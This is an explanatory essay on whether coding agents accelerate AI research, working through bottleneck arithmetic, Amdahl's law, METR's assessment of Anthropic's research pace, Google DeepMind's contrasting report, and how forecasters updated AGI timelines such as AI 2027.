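An imaginary team has four programmers and a lead. The programmers together have 80 hours a week to write code, and each change takes 8 hours to write, so they produce 10 changes a week. Only the lead knows the system well enough to approve them. She has 20 hours a week for this and spends 2 hours on each change, so she can also handle 10.

Now suppose agents cut the writing time from 8 hours to 2. The programmers could write 40 changes a week, but the lead still has only 20 hours to review them. If an agent's summaries save her 10 minutes per change, she can approve 10.9 changes a week. Finished output rises by 9%, although writing is four times as fast.

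The programmers now need about 22 hours to write those changes. They spend the other 58 hours building 29 small internal tools a week, which need no approval and take 2 hours each instead of 20. If each tool is worth a twentieth of an ordinary change, together they are worth about one and a half changes.

| Quantity | Before | With agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on a task | 8 hours per change | 2 hours per change | 4 times as fast |
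| Value of work per week | 10 changes' worth | 12.4 changes' worth | Up 24% |
| Finished output per week | 10 changes | 10.9 changes | Up 9% |
| Money earned | Fixed subscriptions | The same subscriptions | None, before the cost of AI |

All four programmers could truthfully say that they write changes four times as fast and build tools ten times as fast. But the company would earn no more until the better product attracted customers or let it raise prices, and meanwhile it would have to pay for the agents. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026. At that rate, agents for these four programmers would cost about $3,400 a month.

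Demirer and colleagues use a smoother version of this idea, in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage produces *A* times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ measures how strongly output depends on the previous stage, and ρ depends on how easily more code can replace human effort. Their estimates imply a ρ of −3, which means that more code is a poor substitute for human effort. With θ set at 0.5 for illustration, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, while ten times the code, or even an unlimited amount, raises it by only 26%. After one more stage of the same kind, the 26% gain shrinks to 10%.

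Both calculations hold human effort at the later stages fixed, but a real team would reorganize. If the lead taught the four programmers to approve one another's work, the five of them would have 100 hours a week for changes that each take 3 hours 50 minutes to write and review. They could finish 26 a week, 2.6 times as many as before. Then they might run short of good ideas. If customers have only 12 requests a week worth building, the other 14 changes would increase output but add little value, and deciding what to build would limit the team's progress.

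The team could also let agents review the changes, as the company with the doubled target largely did. That would remove the limit at once, but the lead would then have to trust changes that no person had read.

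## Whether coding agents speed up AI research itself

An AI company is in much the same position as the imaginary team whose lead could not approve changes as fast as agents wrote them, but its product is the next AI model. If agents help to build a better model, that model can run better agents. The feedback claim, that coding agents will speed up the research that leads to AGI, is therefore a chain of four steps:

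1. Agents do more of the engineering in AI research.
2. Researchers get results from their experiments sooner.
3. Better models arrive sooner than they otherwise would.
4. Those models do a larger share of the next round of research.

The gain can shrink at every step. Uplift measures how much faster people work, so it describes the first two steps. The third is about the pace of progress, or how fast AI capabilities improve compared with an earlier period. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that this pace has roughly doubled at Anthropic. A month earlier, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up at Google DeepMind.

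### What happens when only part of the work gets faster

If agents speed up a share *s* of the work by a factor *k*, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, half of them spent on coding and half waiting for experiments to run. If agents do the coding ten times faster, it takes 5 days instead of 50. The project then takes 55 days, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take 50 days, so faster coding alone can at most double its speed. To make the project four times as fast, agents would have to do five-sixths of the work ten times faster.

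Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report on how the company uses its models, describes an example at the company. Agents write so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and employees produce more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change as well. When the company tested this reviewer on old code, it found that the reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot's website.

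The formula can underestimate the speedup because it assumes that people keep working in the same way. A researcher waiting for one experiment can start another, or have an agent redesign the first to finish sooner. But every experiment needs computing power. Testing a new training method usually means training a small model with it, and a team with enough chips for ten such tests a week can still run only ten, even if agents write the code for a hundred.

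The final training run also limits how much coding agents can speed up AI research. Suppose a company needs nine months to produce a new model, including three months of training. If agents reduced the other six months to nothing, new models would arrive three times as often. Any further speedup would require agents to make the training itself more efficient.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

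Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that researchers would need far more than a twofold uplift for progress to double its pace.

AI models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find methods that get more out of it. A method that produces an equally good model with a third of the computing power has a "compute multiplier" of 3. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows fourfold and new methods are worth another fourfold, for 16-fold growth in total. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which is 256-fold growth. If computing power still grows only fourfold, new methods have to contribute the other 64-fold, which is three normal years' worth. If methods normally supply two-thirds of progress instead of half, doubling the pace requires researchers to find them 2.5 times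 as fast.

Finding a method takes both people and experiments. Cotra assumes for simplicity that the two matter equally, so that nine times as much labour with the same chips produces new methods only three times as fast, since √9 = 3. If *a* is the share of progress that normally comes from methods and *L* is the uplift to labour, these assumptions give

pace = (1 − a) + a√L

| Labour uplift | Pace if methods are half of progress | Pace if methods are two-thirds |
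|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The first two rows agree with estimates from the spring of 2026. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Ryan Greenblatt put the true labour uplift at Anthropic at about 1.6, which Todd translates into progress about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic's researchers gave a typical figure of 4, and the company estimated that an uplift of that size would less than double the pace of progress.

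Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, explains in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that an uplift of 4 would mean AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee could work four hours for each hour that passed. Those hours would include meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considered an uplift that large very unlikely for the models of that spring.

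Ideas also become harder to find, because researchers try the easy ones first. A company that has moved at double speed for some months reaches the hard ones earlier, while its human staff keeps growing at about the old rate. The help from AI must keep increasing to hold the new pace. Allowing for this, Cotra guesses that the uplift needed by November 2026 was about 10.

Cotra notes that her estimate of 10 is close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who now put their uplift at about 12. The match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because her estimate depends on a guess about how much labour matters compared with chips, and the staff are assessing themselves. Programmers who did the same in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

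### Code and experiments at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, compared with a few percent before Claude Code came out. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The figures show that coding agents have increased the output of code at one company, but not how much the extra code is worth.

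Kwa tried to estimate this from the eightfold figure alone. He argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model implies that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher achieves. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about the code is doubtful because agents can write wordy code, and on GitHub a 17-fold rise in lines came with only 1.3 times as many releases.

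For the second step, Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it a program that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the program run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that real training runs would not speed up by anything like 52 times, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting program is. The improvement between models is still large, and in METR's November pilot, people with a newer model also finished a similar task 1.8 times as fast.

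Both tests fix the goal and the scoring in advance, so they show faster experiments only on that kind of task. Anthropic also has evidence from less clearly defined work. When a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible. It took about two hours to do what would normally take two or three days. On the most open-ended tasks that staff gave it, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another copy of Claude judged whether it had succeeded, and staff may have changed which tasks they assigned.

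Anthropic's surveys also show steep growth in reported productivity. In February 2026, according to Todd, the median researcher reported being twice as productive with Claude Opus 4.6. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported being four times as productive with Mythos Preview, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In another survey, one of 18 people thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

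In its February risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that its models could not yet automate research. METR (2026) criticized the survey's small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer choices, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Because of these flaws, the survey couldn't show whether the models could automate research.

### Research taste

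Research taste is skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Someone with good taste drops a dead end after two days instead of two months, and can tell when a surprising result is probably a bug. Taste matters more as agents get faster, because a team that can run any experiment still has to choose which ones to use its chips for. Anthropic says people still have better research taste than AI.

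Anthropic used records of real work to test one small part of AI research, choosing the next step in an investigation. Its staff found 129 moments when a researcher investigating a problem with Claude had taken a detour. They showed various models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, given the rest of the session, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. It preferred the choice made by Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

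The test used only moments when Anthropic's researchers had gone wrong, so it doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was strong, models did better only about 20% of the time. If we combine the 64% and 20% figures, a model would make the better choice most of the time only if researchers went wrong in more than two-thirds of their decisions. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, though with 129 moments each figure has a margin of error of about eight points.

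Anthropic had a team of Claude agents study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

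The agents had good ideas about how to raise the score. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the winning method did not carry over cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. Noticing early that a method will fail at full size is a large part of taste in AI research. On a more open-ended task in June, METR saw the newer Mythos 5 make poor choices about what to measure.

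Anthropic argues that the need for research taste won't hold everything up, because ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If agents do that work and people spend their time choosing directions, each person can direct far more research. This seems right but incomplete. Anthropic also writes that large-scale progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a company can run. If so, chips matter even more once agents do this work.

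### A scale for measuring progress

A single benchmark can't measure whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, because a test that is too hard for the models of 2023 is too easy for those of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, 37 in the spring of 2026, into one score for each model.

The method estimates how capable the models are and how hard the tests are at the same time, from the full table of results. A model gets a high score for doing well on tests that other strong models find hard. Epoch AI used this approach for a mathematics index on the same scale, with the formula

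p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here *p* is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If *a*(θ − *b*) is 2, the chance is 88%. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as enough other models took both tests.

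Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 on the scale, and GPT-5 is at 150. According to Mantell and Stewart, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were both at 166 in October 2026. A point doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of useful work, so "twice as fast" means only that scores rise by twice as many points a year.

Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which includes internal benchmarks and unreleased models. Todd could not get a clear account of how the two differ, but his best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks and Epoch AI's depends more on advanced mathematics. Coding and agent tasks are more relevant to the feedback claim, but they are also the easiest for companies to train for.

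### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they worked from about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and from internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR published its conclusions on 5 November.

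Its main estimate is that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The LessWrong user dprkay puts the new trend at 29 points a year (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026), which would make the old one about 15.

The result depends a good deal on how one does the calculation:

| Calculation | Recent pace compared with earlier |
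|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, counting models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Earlier estimate, before the newest internal models | About 1.7 |
| dprkay's fit, with a one-off jump | 1.63 after the jump |

The fourth row comes from Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. He argues that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump in the spring of 2026 and no lasting change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

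METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case its later rise looks steeper than it was and 1.9 is too high. Alternatively, rival companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. That would inflate the rivals' scores, and a comparison that includes them could understate Anthropic's real gain. Overall, METR estimates a doubling, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

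METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. The 80% applies to the increase in pace, so if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI added about 0.7 and other causes added about 0.2. AI alone would then have raised the pace to 1.7, and the formula based on Cotra's assumptions gives a labour uplift of four to six for that pace. If the true acceleration is only 1.4, the formula gives an uplift of two to three, which is only slightly more than sceptics of the staff surveys would accept.

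Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of progress in training methods and details of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge the 80% figure. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

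There were smaller problems too. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also pointed out that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

It is hard to say which answer Anthropic would have preferred. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might well like to hear about fast progress. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry in September to slow down.

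Anthropic's own estimates had been close to METR's for some time. In August, its public risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Anthropic nevertheless thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Benzinga (2026) adds that Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy for the models.

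Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2, which is met when capabilities improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, the company decided that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger it, a decision Mowshowitz (2026) objects to in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The public data give an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so they can't show whether Anthropic is above or below 2.

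For the third step of the chain, METR has measured faster progress on benchmarks at one company. METR judges that AI caused most of it, based on evidence that few people have seen. Both the measurement and the judgement apply to well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to more general ability in the real world uncertain.

### Other explanations for faster progress

Progress has sped up before without help from coding agents. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to older results and checking how well it predicted later ones. For the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

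That speed-up began in 2024, before Claude Code existed, so coding agents cannot have started it. But reasoning models can't easily also explain METR's finding, because most of METR's baseline period came after those models appeared. Something else must have changed to account for a further doubling since October 2025.

One possible explanation for the faster progress is a single unusually large model. On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd thought in the spring that this was most likely either a fluke or the result of a large increase in training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times larger. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also cites leaked information about a new class of Anthropic models above the existing Opus class.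 Moving to a bigger class of model raises scores once, after which progress could slow again.

Later models stayed above the old trend, which weakens the fluke explanation. METR also saw Anthropic's records of training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. That is strong evidence that the larger model is not the full explanation, though it could be part of it. When dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a new slope afterwards, the points fitted quite well, and the new slope was 1.63 times the old. Forecasts need to separate the jump from the steeper slope, because a company can sustain a steeper slope for years but can't repeat a one-off jump.

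Anthropic may also have tuned its models to its own benchmarks, a possibility Forecasting AI Futures raised about Mythos Preview. Todd's prediction for that model allows a rough check. He estimated from its score on Anthropic's index that it would have an 80% time horizon of about 6 hours. METR later measured 3.1 hours for an early version. The model still outperformed its predecessors on METR's test, but by about one doubling less than Anthropic's index had suggested.

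The 1.9 figure may also be inflated, but tuning would explain a faster rise only if it increased after October 2025, because constant tuning would raise all the scores without changing the slope. The growing number of benchmarks that models have nearly mastered could bias the figure in either direction. METR notes that the true acceleration could be lower, for example because the baseline period was unusually slow, or higher, for example because full automation may be closer than it looks.

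### Google DeepMind reports no speed-up

Google's October report finds that some parts of research are becoming automated, with people still involved, but that AI has not significantly accelerated research from end to end. So at Google the first step of the chain has happened, at least in part, without the third, which is consistent with Amdahl's law.

Google's agents may have been worse than Anthropic's, or its researchers may have been waiting for chips. The two companies might also have reached the same conclusion if they had been given the same data. Under some methods, METR's estimates for Anthropic went as low as 1.1, a 10% gain that few people would call significant.

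On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Anthropic instead uses it for a system that designs and develops its own successor without people, and says that it has not reached that point.

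With the weaker meaning, Kavukcuoglu's remark and the October report can both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress at Google might have slowed without AI, and AI could be a major factor in keeping it steady. The agents may also have made a difference in the weeks since the report. Faster releases are poor evidence for that, because a company can release its models more often without improving them faster. Epoch AI had to correct for this in its April analysis.

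The public ECI allows a rough comparison of the two companies. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and Google's hasn't changed, Anthropic should be pulling ahead. It wasn't in October, when Mantell and Stewart noted that Gemini was closer to the best models than at any time since February. This is only weak evidence against a doubling, because the index leaves out Anthropic's unreleased models and Google may have had one good release.

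### Whether better models keep speeding up research

The fourth step turns a one-time gain into a feedback loop. AI progress will keep accelerating only if each new model speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Nobody has measured whether this happens, and the case for it is mostly inference from the past year.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". In September, METR had judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. It based its view of the model's abilities partly on a contest to train a small language model quickly, another task with a clear score.

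The loop doesn't need full automation, however. METR criticized Anthropic's February report for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research while people were still involved. The loop depends on how strongly each gain leads to the next, which *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates into three relationships: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models.

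Davidson is most impressed by the first relationship, because a moderate rise in ECI scores seems to have brought a large increase in useful labour at Anthropic. He argues that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should instead become more optimistic about the third relationship, because Anthropic must then have got more progress out of the same effort.

He changed his mind only slightly about the second, where computing power is the obstacle. Progress at twice the old pace without more chips than usual rules out the strongest bottleneck theories, in which extra labour is nearly worthless, but there could still be a bottleneck at three or four times the old pace. Some training methods may also work only in very large models, and researchers can't discover those methods faster than the company can afford to train such models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams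 Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis.

By the simple formula used earlier, the loop could need ever larger uplifts to keep speeding up progress. If methods supply half of progress, researchers need an uplift of 9 to double the pace and 49 to double it again, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at 2 in February 2026 and at about 12 in the autumn. If those reports are accurate, 49 might be only one or two generations of models away. But if they are as far off as the programmers' estimates in METR's first trial, the company may not have reached 9 yet.

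## When new evidence should move a forecast, and how forecasters moved theirs

Several forecasters moved their forecast dates by years in 2026, largely because of reports that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Others looked at the same agents and hardly changed their forecasts. Both reactions can be reasonable, because new evidence should change a forecast only to the extent that it was more likely under one view of the future than under another.

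### How far one fact should move a forecast

Suppose that at the start of 2025, Anna gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. She thought that coding agents as good as those of 2026 were 90% likely if AGI was coming that soon and 50% likely if it wasn't. Out of 100 possible futures, then, AGI arrives by the end of 2030 in 30, and good agents appear in 27 of those. Good agents also appear in 35 of the other 70. Now that the agents exist, only those 62 futures remain possible, and AGI arrives by the end of 2030 in 27 of them, so Anna should raise her forecast from 30% to about 44%.

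Ben agreed that good agents were 90% likely if AGI was near. But he thought programming was easy to automate because tests can check it, so he considered good agents 85% likely even if AGI was far off. Out of 100 possible futures, he would expect good agents in 86.5, and AGI would be near in 27 of those. Seeing good agents should therefore raise his forecast from 30% to only 31%.

The rule behind this is Bayes' theorem. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

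new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if AGI is soon / chance of the evidence if it isn't)

A 30% chance means odds of 3/7, or 0.43. Anna's evidence was 1.8 times as likely if AGI was soon as if it wasn't (0.9/0.5), so her odds rise to 0.77, or a 44% chance. Ben's ratio is only 1.06, so his forecast should hardly move. Neither should the forecast of someone who had firmly predicted that AI would automate coding in 2026, because she had already assumed it would happen when she chose her date for AGI.

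Evidence that can move a forecast one way must be able to move it the other way. If agents had stayed poor, Anna would have been left with 3 futures out of 38 and should have lowered her forecast to 8%. She had given good agents a 62% chance, so the weighted average of 44% and 8% is 30%, where she started. A forecaster who expects next year's news to move their AGI date earlier should therefore move it now.

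Ben's 85% may reflect hindsight, though, because once agents are good, it is easy to believe you always expected them. The best protection against this is to write predictions down beforehand, as several of the forecasters below did.

### Dates for automated coding and dates for AGI

Many of the dates in this debate are for milestones that come before AGI. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts three successive milestones. The first, Automated Coder, is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The second, Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The third, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is what the project means by "AGI".

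A better coding agent is direct evidence about the first milestone, but it is evidence about the third only if the remaining steps are short or the agents shorten them. Cotra (2026) writes in *Six milestones for AI automation* that, for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing its definition can double or triple the median forecast. Cotra had counted AI research as fully automated if a leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses about 5%, which is a stricter test.

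Both also forecast an easier milestone called parity, at which a field would be better off losing all its human workers than going back to the AI of 2020. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives their medians as of that spring:

| Milestone | Cotra | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Parity in AI research | Early 2030 | Early 2031 |
| Parity in everything needed to build and improve AI, including mines and factories | Mid-2032 | Late 2034 (also covers winning wars) |

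Subtracting one median from another can mislead about the gap between two milestones. Greenblatt's medians for research parity and TED-AI were about 3.5 years apart, but if research parity came before 2035, he expected TED-AI to take only about 1.75 years more. The figures differ because each step might take very long. If two independent steps each have a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten, the median for each is one year. But the chance that both take one year is only 36%, so the median for the pair is 11 years.

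Forecasters can disagree in opposite directions about an earlier and a later milestone. In a comment on LessWrong's copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), apparently by Greenblatt, the writer expected Automated Coder sooner than Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project did, but TED-AI later.

### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

AI 2027, published in April 2025, describes a year in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually everything. Not all of its authors expected this to happen in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, though he still considered 2027 the single most likely year. Others on the team had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and one suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile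 case for speed.

The AI 2027 scenario contained many numerical predictions, so its authors could check its accuracy. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised this to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data.

The accuracy of AI 2027's predictions varied a lot between measures. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. METR's 80% time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace of AI 2027's published curve. That curve contained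 an error, however. The horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the actual model, which put them on schedule.

We can turn a pace into a date by stretching the scenario's calendar. AI 2027 puts the start of its final phase about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's speed, those 21 months become 32, so the phase would start at the end of 2027 and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. At 75%, the phase would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and after accounting for that, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030 from the 65% figure.

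A single pace is a crude summary because it averages measures as different as a company's share price and its models' test scores. AI's uplift to research, the measure closest to the feedback claim, was behind schedule, mainly because the scenario's authors had since lowered their estimate of that uplift in early 2025. Naam found a much bigger shortfall by comparing the scenario with data from inside AI companies. The tasks that agents completed at 80% reliability in AI 2027 were 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured and 114 times as long as those Google measured. Yet by November, the scenario's authors thought AI's uplift to research was five months ahead of their schedule.

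### Later dates in December 2025, earlier ones in April 2026

In December 2025 the project replaced the forecasting model behind AI 2027. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

The timing was unlucky, since programmers were just discovering the agents released that November. By April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had also moved their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier.

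Kokotajlo had changed two inputs. He now thought that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of work to one. A rough calculation shows how much each change is worth. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, and a work year is about 2,000 hours:

| Assumptions | Doublings needed | Months |
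|---|---|---|
| Three work years, doubling every 5.5 months | 12.3 | 68 |
| One work year, doubling every 5.5 months | 10.7 | 59 |
| One work year, doubling every 4 months | 10.7 | 43 |

Forty-three months from February 2026 is September 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028. The doublings would have to speed up to reach his date, and forecasters disagree strongly about whether they will.

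Kokotajlo based the shorter doubling time on measurements, but he lowered the requirement on his own judgement, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The same model had also added a high point to the trend and helped to justify the shorter doubling time, so he may have counted some of the same evidence twice.

The project also gave a little weight to the opinions of researchers at AI companies who expected automated research sooner than it did. Its reasoning follows the same rule as Anna's. If nobody at the companies had thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some did must be a reason to believe it. This is a weak reason, since a few enthusiasts at AI companies would probably say so in almost any future. A prominent prediction of this kind came in May, when X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully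 automated AI R&D* (2026) relayed an Axios report that Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of fully autonomous AI research by the end of 2028 above 60%.

### The August model, which starts from uplift

A basic weakness of using time horizons to forecast automated coding is that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. It might be one year or three, or perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) therefore introduced a method based on coding uplift among software engineers at AI companies.

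In its simplest form, the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. They subtract 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all. If *U* is today's uplift, *A* is the uplift at which a company would rather keep its AI than its engineers, and *D* is the doubling time, the wait is

*D* × log₂((*A* − 1) / (*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. After successive doublings, the uplift itself is 3, 5, 9 and 17, and it reaches 20 after about 4.25 doublings. At 5 months each, that takes 21 months. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

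| Doubling time | Wait from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 8 months | 34 months | June 2029 |

The starting speedup matters less than one might expect. If AI makes engineers only 1.5 times as fast, the wait grows by exactly one doubling time, which is 5 months. Kokotajlo treated a speedup of 1.04 as roughly a lower bound because METR's second trial had measured it. Even at that speedup, the wait is 44 months instead of 21. Raising the required speedup from 20 to 32, the median in the project's full model, adds less than 4 months.

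Kokotajlo based his doubling time mostly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every 2 months. Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. He chose 5 months partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

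Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but overestimating by a constant factor would not affect the estimated doubling time. If they always reported twice the true gain, the early and late figures would both be doubled, and the growth rate between them would be the same. The estimated doubling time would be too short only if staff came to exaggerate more, which is possible because enthusiasm for agents rose sharply over the same months.

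Lifland and colleagues also ran the forecast from time horizons and from the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, but the agreement is less impressive because he chose the inputs for all three himself. The team acknowledged that they might have favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they had mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing.

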